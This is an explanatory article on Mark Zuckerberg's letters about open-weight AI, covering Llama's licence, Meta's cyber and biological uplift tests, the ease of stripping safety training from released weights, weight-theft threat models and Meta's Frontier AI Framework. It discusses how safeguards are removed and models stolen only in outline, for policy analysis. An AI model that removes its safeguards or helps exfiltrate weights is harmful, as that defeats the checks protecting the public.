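# Mark Zuckerberg's public letters on open-source AI and personal superintelligence

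## Open model weights and Meta's Llama models before the first letter

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has published three letters about artificial intelligence. "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" appeared on 23 July 2024, "Personal Superintelligence" in July 2025 and "The Future is for Everyone" in August 2026. All three are about who should have powerful AI and on what terms.

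### What the weights are and what their holder can do

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nearly everything it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. The program that runs them is small, about a thousand lines of C according to a reader's comment under *Zuckerberg* (2024), a notice of the first letter on the Linux news site LWN. Anyone who has the file of weights therefore has the model. A developer can keep that file on its own servers and let outsiders use the model only through a service, which makes it a closed model, as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were in 2024. If the developer publishes the file, as Meta did with its Llama models, the model is called open-weight.

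The customer of a closed service sends text to the developer and gets text back. The developer decides what the model will refuse and can change or withdraw the model at any time. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on private machines, so confidential data stays on those machines. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples to change its behaviour, or use its outputs to train another, usually smaller model (distillation). In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected distillation to be the main practical effect of Meta's July 2024 release, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not want customers using their models that way.

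Running a large model on private hardware takes a lot of memory. The largest Llama model of 2024 had 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A standard machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors holds 640 gigabytes, so Meta spread the model over two machines. The 8-billion-weight version needs about 16 gigabytes. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) expected it or its variants to run comfortably on consumer hardware.

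Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of text, which gives it its knowledge, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The refusals come from fairly small, late changes to the weights, which more training can undo. Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported stripping the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in minutes, for 50 cents. With Llama 3.1 Meta published the pre-trained versions too, so a user could start from a model that had never had safety training. Meta also supplied Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers, but only if the user switches it on. In Meta's English-language tests it cut the rate of policy-violating answers by 86 per cent and roughly doubled the rate of needless refusals.

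A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, which Ladish called "a decision that can never be undone". If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it, cut off users who abuse it or shut it down. Once other people have downloaded the weights of an open model, the developer has no technical means of reaching those copies. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it.

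### The Llama licence and the phrase "open source"

Zuckerberg calls such models open source. The term has an older and stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Definition, which the non-profit Open Source Initiative maintains, requires that anyone be allowed to use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. Publishing weights does not by itself grant those permissions, which depend on the licence.

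Meta wrote its own licence for the Llama models. The version on its *Llama 3.1 8B* page lets users use, copy, modify and redistribute the models worldwide for free, for both commercial and research purposes. Users must display "Built with Llama" on products that contain the models. If they train a model with Llama's outputs and distribute it, its name must begin with "Llama". Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. An acceptable use policy prohibits many activities, including military work, weapons development, the operation of critical infrastructure, fraud and spam.

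A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". The clause dates from Llama 2, and Fortune (2023) called it a move to lock out rivals. Zuckerberg gave a milder reason in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that resell the model should share the revenue, so they should "come talk to us" first. The clause fits that explanation only loosely, because a company above the threshold needs permission even to use the model internally, while a small cloud company can resell it without asking.

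Meta loosened one restriction in the Llama licence just as the first letter came out. In *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, the blogger kemitchell (2024) compared the new licence with April's and found that Meta had dropped a ban on using Llama or its outputs to improve other language models. Meta now advertised distillation, which the April licence had largely prohibited.

This did not satisfy the Open Source Initiative, which had objected since Llama 2. Its statement *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* said Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". The Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to discriminate against persons or groups (point 5), as Meta's user threshold does, or against fields of endeavour (point 6), as its acceptable use policy does. The Initiative did not dispute that Meta might want to hold back competitors,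 but it denied that a licence which does so is open source. It opposed limits on use because nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets, and Meta's policy excludes areas, such as critical infrastructure, where a language model might do a lot of good. A later statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, extended the verdict to the whole Llama 3 series and accused Meta of "open washing". It also complained that newer licences shut out people in the European Union, though the Llama 3.1 text has no such clause.

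Contributors to the Initiative's forum were also annoyed. *Case-in-Point*, a post about Zuckerberg's letter, cited Microsoft's Shared Source programme of about 2004, which mostly let people read code but not modify it. Microsoft had at least used a name other than "open source". The post suggested that if Llama was the Windows of AI, perhaps AI needed a Linux, though supplying one was not the Initiative's job. In the forum thread on *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, another contributor wanted the Initiative to send letters enforcing its trademark.

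Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, praised the letter as a "fascinating" and "influential document" but concluded that the battle over the term "open source" was lost. Xataka On's *Mark Zuckerberg Keeps Saying That His AI Model Is Open Source* quotes a harsher remark Willison made to Ars Technica, that Zuckerberg's use of the term was "a small-scale act of cultural vandalism".

A better licence would still leave Llama's training data undisclosed. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their makers disclose, records that nothing is known about the data behind Llama 3.1. Another LWN reader compared the weights to a compiled program and the training data to its source code. The analogy is imperfect, because fine-tuning makes weights far easier to modify than most compiled software. Still, outsiders could adapt Llama but could not rebuild it or check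 what had gone into it, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open source" for what Meta released.

### From a research licence to general release

Meta adopted this policy in steps. SK Telecom's *Llama 2 Community License Guide* records that Meta announced the first Llama in February 2023 for non-commercial research only. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied, but within about a week an anonymous user had posted them on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely to be retrieved. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 and allowed commercial use below the 700 million threshold. It released the two smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on 18 April 2024, while it was still training the 405-billion-weight model.

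In his interview with Patel, published the same day, Zuckerberg presented openness as a strong inclination with exceptions. He said he had not "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". Meta would stop if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and it felt that releasing the model would not be responsible.

Patel asked what such a change might look like. Zuckerberg found that hard to answer in the abstract. He argued that any product can behave badly and that what matters is whether Meta can mitigate the behaviour. Patel replied that if the mitigation is fine-tuning, anyone with the weights can fine-tune it away, and gave the example of a model able to tell a user why a smallpox sample had failed to grow. "That's true," Zuckerberg said, agreeing that it was an issue that people in bad faith would try to strip out the protections. But he worried more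 about one untrustworthy government or company having an AI far stronger than everyone else's. He reasoned that if strong AI is widespread, an attacker with a weaker system will mostly fail against defenders with a better one. Patel pointed out that this works for software security but may not work for bioweapons. Zuckerberg conceded that he did not know "that everything in the world is like that", and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of the training.

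So the condition had no threshold. Patel said he wished Meta, like other labs, had a written framework listing the specific findings that would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk but said Meta was focusing on present harms such as fraud and violence.

A second condition was commercial. Patel asked whether Meta would still give away a model that cost $10 billion and was entirely safe. Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." He cited as a precedent the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its server and data-centre designs. Suppliers standardised on them, prices fell, and Meta saved billions. If outsiders found a way to run Llama 10 per cent more cheaply, Meta would save a lot on a budget of tens of billions. He also wanted never to depend on another company's closed model, after years of Apple telling him which features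 he could launch on its phones. But Meta does not publish Instagram's code, and he conceded that the commercial case would change if the model became "more of the product itself", which he did not think had happened yet.

### Llama 3.1 405B

The model that Meta released alongside the first letter was its largest by a wide margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, describes a dense Transformer, a network that uses all its weights for every word fragment, or token, it processes. Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens of text, about half of them general knowledge and a quarter mathematics and reasoning, with code and non-English text making up the rest. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

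$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This matches the training compute Meta reports, which is almost fifty times what it used for the largest Llama 2 model. Training took 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours, or about eighty days on 16,000 GPUs.

Meta called the result the first frontier-level open-source model, meaning one that belonged among the most capable of its time. Its own scores, in per cent, mostly bear that out by the standards of July 2024:

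| Benchmark | Subject | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (zero-shot) | General knowledge | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Nexus | Using software tools | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

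Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. On HumanEval, the margin of error is nearly five points either way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead on GPQA is harder to dismiss. Meta also had people compare pairs of answers. It reported that Llama had wins and losses against both rivals and trailed Claude in coding and reasoning.

Outside reviewers were slightly less enthusiastic. Willison found the benchmarks competitive with both closed models, and Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy* placed the model "directly in the ballpark" of GPT-4o. After collecting early users' reactions, Mowshowitz judged it the best open-weight model available but somewhat behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in practice. Either way, the gap between open-weight models and the leading companies' commercial models had become small.

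### Meta's tests for help with attacks

Before the release Meta tested for uplift: whether the model made people better at planning attacks than they already were with a search engine.

Meta recruited its own staff to test whether Llama 3.1 405B helped people carry out cyberattacks. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's paper on the security tests, reports that 141 employees volunteered and 62 finished, of whom 31 were experts in offensive security and 31 were technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour on a hacking exercise with a search engine, then an hour on a different exercise with the search engine and the model. Meta recorded how far and how fast they progressed through four phases: surveying the network, spotting a possible vulnerability, exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges on the machine. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone worked without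 the model first, so any benefit from practice would have counted in its favour, which makes the result a bit more reassuring. But with only 31 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

Meta also tested whether the 405-billion-parameter model could carry out cyberattacks by itself. In 23 runs against a machine with known vulnerabilities, it found open ports and network services efficiently but never broke in. In a simulated phishing test, which used personalised messages to trick a target, it succeeded in 14 per cent of attempts and the smaller 70-billion-parameter model in 24 per cent. Those figures are weak evidence about human victims, since Llama 3 70B both simulated the target and judged the outcome.

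The chemical and biological study used teams of two, some with no formal training and others with moderate scientific or operational experience. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan for acquiring an agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it in an attack. Control teams had the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. Meta found that using Llama 3 did not significantly improve the plans, either overall or when it separated the results by model and type of weapon, and it rated the added risk from release as low. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions a calculation showing that the sample was large enough, but gives neither the number of teams nor their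 scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed. Mowshowitz, who expected the model to be harmless anyway, objected that the teams should have had a version with its safeguards removed, since an attacker would use that version.

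## The July 2024 letter: the case for open-source AI and its critics

Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. Billy Perrigo of TIME called the letter "a deft political move" and named two bills that lawmakers were considering, SB 1047 in California and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, which would have restricted which models a company like Meta could publish. Mowshowitz noted that Llama 3.1 405B used too little training compute for the California bill to cover it, but that the bill would presumably cover the largest Llama 4 model, which Meta had yet to build.

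### The analogy with Linux

Zuckerberg began with operating systems. In the passage IT-Online quotes, he recalled that the big technology companies once spent heavily on their own closed versions of Unix, and that it was hard to imagine building such advanced software any other way. Then Linux caught on, at first because developers could change the code and it cost less. Over time it also became more advanced and more secure, and more tools supported it.

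Zuckerberg expected AI to follow the same course as Linux. Constellation Research's *Meta launches Llama 3.1 450B and for Zuckerberg it's personal* reproduces his assessment that Llama 2 had matched only an older generation of models and Llama 3 was competitive with the best, and his forecast that future Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. In an interview with the newsletter writer Rowan Cheung at the time of the release, he admitted that he had expected AI to follow Linux's course before and had been wrong.

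Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and broadly supported the letter, thought the comparison with operating systems failed because language models are made differently. Many people can each contribute a small piece to an operating system, but a language model needs one organisation to plan and pay for a huge training run, and new versions come out slowly. No amount of fine-tuning by outsiders would turn Llama 2 into Llama 3.1. If Llama overtook the closed models, it would be largely because Meta had trained a better model, and Meta's rivals could spend money on training too.

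Mowshowitz objected to the Linux analogy on safety grounds. A flaw in Linux mostly harms the person running it, who therefore wants to fix it and usually gets the chance to try again. Someone who runs an AI model to defraud strangers has no such motive, because the harm falls on other people. This contrast is slightly overstated, since criminals do use hijacked Linux servers to attack third parties, but the owner of a hijacked server still wants it repaired.

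### What developers gain

Zuckerberg argued that open models would let developers train and fine-tune on their own data, keep that data in-house, and stop worrying that a supplier would change the model or its terms. They would also be backing what he expected to become the standard. Lambert considered most of these advantages "largely accepted now", and even Mowshowitz conceded that developers would gain privacy and freedom of action.

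The claim about cost met more resistance. Zuckerberg wrote that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own infrastructure for about half of what GPT-4o cost. Alyssa Vance, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, "laughed out loud" and listed what a developer would need for this to hold:

- millions of dollars' worth of dedicated hardware;
- a full-time team of engineers to run it;
- software that Meta had released without announcing it, so that almost nobody knew it existed;
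- enough demand for dozens of simultaneous users at every hour of the year;
- a business small enough for Meta's licence to cover it.

The condition about demand matters most. An owner of hardware pays for it even when no one is using it, so the cost of each answer depends on how busy the machines are. A customer of OpenAI pays only for the text it sends and receives.

Developers could also rent Llama from a hosting company. Lambert found hosts charging $3 to $9 per million input tokens and $3 to $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. A job with three million input tokens and one million output tokens would have cost $30 with GPT-4o, and between $12 and $42 with Llama. A small developer could therefore save more than half without owning any hardware, if it shopped around and accepted a slightly weaker model. Open weights let competing companies sell the same model,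 which made shopping around possible. According to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, Meta had lined up 25 partners to offer it.

### Meta's own interest

Zuckerberg said openly that the release was meant to help Meta. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024) quotes his complaint that Apple taxes developers, applies "arbitrary rules" and blocks new features on its platforms. He had told Patel that he did not want to be in that position again with AI. Mowshowitz, who had little sympathy, asked two chatbots what Apple had stopped, and their answers included tracking users across apps and taking payments without giving Apple a share. He thought Apple was enforcing rules its customers had chosen, since people who wanted a more open phone could buy an Android one.

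Fear of dependence explains why Meta would build its own model, but not why it would publish the weights. Zuckerberg gave three further reasons for publishing them. First, Llama needed a wide ecosystem of tools and efficiency improvements, which would not develop if Meta were the only user. Second, the field was so competitive that Meta would not lose much of a lead by giving away one model. Third, Meta's business was not selling access to models, so an open release would not undercut its revenue the way it would a closed provider's.

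Mowshowitz thought this was inconsistent, because Meta would not need to build a model at great expense if others would soon have models just as good. But the two claims are compatible, since rivals with equally good models can still set terms that Meta dislikes. In that case, Meta gains independence by building its own model and loses little by sharing it.

Lambert described the strategy as commoditising a complement. Complements are products that people use together, so when one gets cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. Meta makes its money from advertising on its social networks, and cheap AI can improve those networks and the tools it gives advertisers. A free Llama also limits what OpenAI can charge. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, compared the strategy to Google giving away Docs while Microsoft charged for Office. Patrick Wendell of the data company Databricks, which offered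 Llama to its customers, thought Zuckerberg was acting defensively, to keep one or two companies from controlling AI as Apple and Google had controlled mobile phones.

Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, quotes the economist Abhishek Nagaraj of the University of California, Berkeley, who called Meta's reasons for giving Llama away "the big puzzle" and the policy "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion that year, while companies such as Goldman Sachs and AT&T got Llama for free. In the same article, Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called the release "a stroke of genius" that had let Meta catch up quickly with the help of thousands of outside developers. She expected subscriptions and advertising to pay for it later, but thought investors would start losing patience if revenue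 had not begun to accelerate by the turn of 2026.

Zuckerberg's case that open source is good for Meta depends heavily on what a model costs. Lambert estimated that Llama 3 cost somewhat over $100 million, which is cheap for Meta, and thought shareholders would take a different view at $1 billion or more. Zuckerberg's case therefore applied to 2024 prices, and he avoided discussing how much later models would cost.

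Zuckerberg also suggested that closed providers had a commercial reason to warn governments about open models. That is fair, though Meta had its own commercial reason to play down the dangers.

### Accidents and the value of many eyes

On safety, Zuckerberg divided harms into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional harms are those that the people running the system did not mean to cause, such as bad health advice from a chatbot. He also put extreme cases in this category, including the worry that a model might copy itself or pursue a goal that harms humanity. Intentional harms occur when someone uses a model to do damage.

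Zuckerberg argued that open models should be much safer against unintentional harm because more people can examine them, and he cited the security record of open-source software. The argument has some merit, since researchers who have the weights can run whatever tests they like and look inside the model, which customers of a closed service cannot do. Lambert agreed that scientists and regulators need models close to the state of the art to understand where the technology is going. But weights are much harder to inspect than code, because nobody can find a fault by reading 405 billion numbers the way a programmer can by reading a line of code. Meta also did not publish the training data, which might explain a fault.

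Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the division leaves out harm that comes from everybody following their own incentives. For example, companies might hand more and more decisions to AI systems and stop having people check them, because any company that kept the checks would fall behind. None of them would want a bad outcome, and no single model would have a bug that a reviewer could find. Closed models can feed the same race, but Mowshowitz argued that a government trying to slow it could put pressure on a few closed providers. Once the weights are public, the government would have to monitor computers everywhere.

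He also charged that Zuckerberg "does not even mention existential or catastrophic risk even to deny" it. Taken literally, this is wrong. Zuckerberg mentioned self-replication and runaway goals, and in a passage that Newton quotes he counted "most of the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity" among the unintentional harms. But Zuckerberg did not explain how outside scrutiny would prevent them, since Meta could not withdraw a published model after outsiders found a dangerous tendency in it. A more accurate criticism would have been that Zuckerberg mentions catastrophe but answers it with an argument about ordinary software bugs.

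### Attackers and defenders with the same model

Zuckerberg proposed judging the risk of intentional harm by whether a model helps an attacker more than a quick Google search would, since models learn from information already on the internet. Meta had used this comparison to design its tests of whether models help attackers. Newton found the argument sound enough for the models of 2024, which he thought could do little more than repeat their training data. He doubted that it would hold for systems that could reason and carry out complicated plans, and noted that Meta was trying to build such systems.

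Zuckerberg conceded that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms, and wrote that the balance of power would then be critical. He argued that large institutions would keep small attackers in check. Even if everyone has a similar generation of model, he reasoned, governments and big companies can run it on far more computers than a criminal can, so they can search for weaknesses and screen for attacks on a larger scale. His example was Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch people who are using weaker ones.

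Mowshowitz thought the example supported the opposite conclusion. Meta can protect its networks because its tools are better than the attackers'. When it publishes its best model, it gives up that advantage and keeps only its advantage in computing power. Zuckerberg assumed that computing power would be enough, but Mowshowitz found no argument for this in the letter.

Andrea Miotti, the director of the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that attackers "only" need to get lucky once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Some arithmetic shows when this matters. If a defender independently stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

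$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

This is an excellent defence against spam, since a user who sees one spam message in a hundred is barely worse off. But a 63 per cent chance of failure is dreadful when an attack could kill many people. More computing power may raise the 99 per cent, but some defences are slow for other reasons. As Miotti pointed out, a virus can spread in days while a treatment may take years to reach people. Zuckerberg had admitted to Patel in April that he did not know whether the logic of software security applied everywhere, but he relied on it in the letter without that caveat.

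Who the larger actors are also matters. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told TIME that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Chaudhry, who is from Pakistan, added that countries with young institutions and few resources were much more exposed to AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation. Zuckerberg's argument is little reassurance to a country where no friendly institution has enough computing power to defend it.

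Ladish objected that an open model's safeguards are cheap to remove. Joshua Saxe, who worked on security at Meta, replied that he respected the concern and that Meta had shown its work by publishing its security tests, a paper on the results and three protective tools. An attacker can leave the tools off, so Saxe's reply depends on the tests, which had found little dangerous ability for an attacker to unlock.

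Most real attacks Ladish knew of had used GPT-4, because attackers, like other users, prefer the better model. He thought Llama 3.1 405B might be the first open-weight model good enough to change that. OpenAI was also starting to let customers fine-tune GPT-4o, but it could shut down an obviously malicious version, which Meta could not do with Llama.

### China and the theft of model weights

Zuckerberg's last argument was against keeping American models closed to deny them to China, as some people wanted. He wrote that this would fail because China is good at espionage, most technology companies are poorly defended, and stealing a model that fits "on a thumb drive" is relatively easy. He argued that closing the models would leave the leading ones in the hands of a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups would lack access to them.

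In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, called the release beneficial but rejected this part of the reasoning. A state that steals a model exploits it in secret, whereas publication spreads it around the world. Heim also asked how Zuckerberg's argument applied to dangerous actors that are not states. A criminal group that could not break into OpenAI could easily download Llama.

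Heim also disputed that theft was so hard to prevent. Weights are easier to protect than code or research ideas, because the files are enormous. Zuckerberg was right that Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 gigabytes, fits on a thumb drive, if the drive holds a terabyte. But a thief first has to get the data out of a guarded system. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes

$$\frac{810 \times 10^{9} \times 8}{10^{9}} = 6480 \text{ seconds}$$

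or a little under two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, it takes seven and a half days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. An engineer can carry a clever idea about a model's design out of the building in their head.

Anthropic adopted this method in May 2025, when it limited the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. It called the limits preliminary and designed its security measures mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. States are harder to defend against. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts on securing model weights and listed 38 ways of stealing them, from bribery to tampering with suppliers' equipment. It agreed with Heim that the weights' size makes theft easier to detect or prevent. But it also recorded severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence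 agencies, Google and Microsoft, and found the best-funded state operations very hard to stop.

Zuckerberg therefore had good grounds for thinking that China could steal a closed model in 2024, but that alone does not justify releasing models openly. Miotti said that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Mowshowitz argued from the same premise that if no company can keep a model secret, any dangerous model will end up in the wrong hands, so the time to prevent that is before anyone builds it. In November 2024, as Goldman notes, Reuters reported that China's army had built military AI applications on an early version of Llama, although Meta's terms forbid military use.

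Zuckerberg also argued that openness would help America compete with China. In an interview carried by Daily Maverick (2024), he said it was unrealistic to expect the United States ever to be years ahead, but that a lead of several months could "compound" over time. He believed that America had got ahead through open, decentralised work and that locking everything down would hamper it. Lambert agreed, at least until someone could measure near-catastrophic risks from AI models. Mowshowitz found it absurd to protect a lead by giving it away, and remarked that nobody maintains Linux to keep America ahead in operating systems. Publishing a model does give rivals whatever lead it represents. Zuckerberg is right only if American companies gain more from building on open models than Chinese companies do, and he gave little reason to expect that beyond close cooperation between the leading companies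 and the government.

### Support for this release and fear of later ones

Elon Musk and Jack Dorsey praised the letter, according to TIME, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recommended it, saying it "nicely covers all the major points" in favour of an open ecosystem. Mowshowitz quoted Karpathy's remark with some irony, since he thought the letter skipped the main objections.

But many of the critics did not object to Llama 3.1 itself. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who worries about catastrophic risk, had looked forward to the release and praised it, but warned that a time was approaching when publishing a frontier model would be irresponsible. Mowshowitz thought Llama 3.1 405B was over 99 per cent likely to be safe enough and judged its direct effect to be good, though he expected some extra spam and phishing. He feared that Meta would keep publishing stronger models until one of them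 was dangerous, and that tests like Meta's would miss the danger. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and later became a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he was not against open models but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

These critics wanted an upper limit on what a company may publish. Zuckerberg had argued against having no open models at all, but as Mowshowitz pointed out, hardly anyone was proposing that. In April, Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed in some qualitative way, but he put no such condition in the letter. Mowshowitz wrote that he would have called the whole thing "net good" if Zuckerberg had affirmed a reasonable policy for future models, even one that set the limit much higher.

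## From Llama to closed models, and the July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence

### Military uses of Llama

Just over three months after the first letter, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use. The report, carried in Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), describes a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belong to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and informing operational decisions. Two researchers at AVIC, an aviation company with ties to the army, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

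Meta replied, correctly, that the army's use was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, but it had no way of taking the weights back. A spokesperson made the better argument that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, pointed out that ChatBIT's makers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, "a drop in the ocean" by the standards of the field. Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Llama strengthened China's army, though it is good evidence that Meta's ban on military use does not stop anyone willing to ignore it.

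Meta relaxed the same ban for the United States that month. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the company was making Llama available to US defence and security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. One partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. NDTV described the change as an exception to the acceptable use policy and reported that Meta had extended it to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clegg argued that the world would adopt an open standard for AI whether or not America took part, so the standard should be American.

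### DeepSeek's open models

The Chinese company DeepSeek soon made that standard harder to secure. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, of which only 37 billion work on any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model much cheaper to train. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about

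$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, less than a tenth of what Meta had spent on Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 beat every other open model and was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the science test GPQA it scored 59.1 per cent, where Meta had reported 51.1 for Llama.

DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. Many people took this for the full cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek had said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of owning the machines. Still, the training run used far fewer GPU-hours than Llama's 30.84 million, which would cost about $62 million at the same rent.

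In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. According to Fortune (2025), Meta set up four "war rooms" in response, and one of its infrastructure directors had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might outperform even the next Llama. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and published, two built on Llama and four on Qwen, a Chinese open-weight alternative.

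Zuckerberg took DeepSeek's R1 as a vindication. Fortune's Alexei Oreskovic quotes him telling investors that there would be a global open-source standard and that "it's important that it's an American standard". He hoped to copy some of DeepSeek's innovations and saw no reason yet to spend less on data centres. On Meta's January 2025 earnings call he also renewed the forecast from his first letter, saying that 2025 "will very well be the year" when Llama and open source became the most advanced and widely used models. Llama 3 had been meant to compete with closed models, and the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead".

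### The Frontier AI Framework

Patel had wanted Meta to write down which findings would stop a release, and Mowshowitz had wanted it to accept some upper limit. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), dated 3 February, did both, at least on paper. Meta began with catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent and described "threat scenarios", essential steps on the way to each. It then defined three levels of risk by how much a model would help someone carry out such a step:

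| Risk level | Effect of the model | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development and limit access to a few experts |
| High | It would help significantly, but not enable the scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | It would not help significantly | Release, with whatever mitigations the tests suggest |

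One scenario was a fully automated break-in to a well-defended corporate network. Another was finding and exploiting flaws that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find in popular, well-protected software. The biological and chemical outcomes included the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skills.

The limits are imprecise. Meta set no numerical threshold for "significant" help, because it thought the science of evaluation was too weak to support one, and left the final judgment to senior managers. In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic found the cyber thresholds "very high" and the mitigations unpromising as far as Meta had described them. Meta also counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could already achieve with existing tools. This is a sensible way to measure what one release adds, but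 it raises Meta's limit whenever another company publishes a stronger model. If every developer uses this test, each can justify its releases by citing the others' models.

The framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not models that escape their developers' control, although Zuckerberg had mentioned self-replicating models in the first letter. It committed Meta to restraint only above the thresholds, and below them Meta still intended "to openly release models to the ecosystem".

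### Llama 4 and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025 and previewed a much larger third, Behemoth, which was still in training. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduces, Meta said Maverick beat GPT-4o on a broad range of benchmarks and matched DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active weights. It also cited Maverick's score of 1417, which put it second on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

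But Meta had earned the score with an "experimental chat version" that it had not released. LMArena's operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable Maverick, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other months-old models. A user whose post appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

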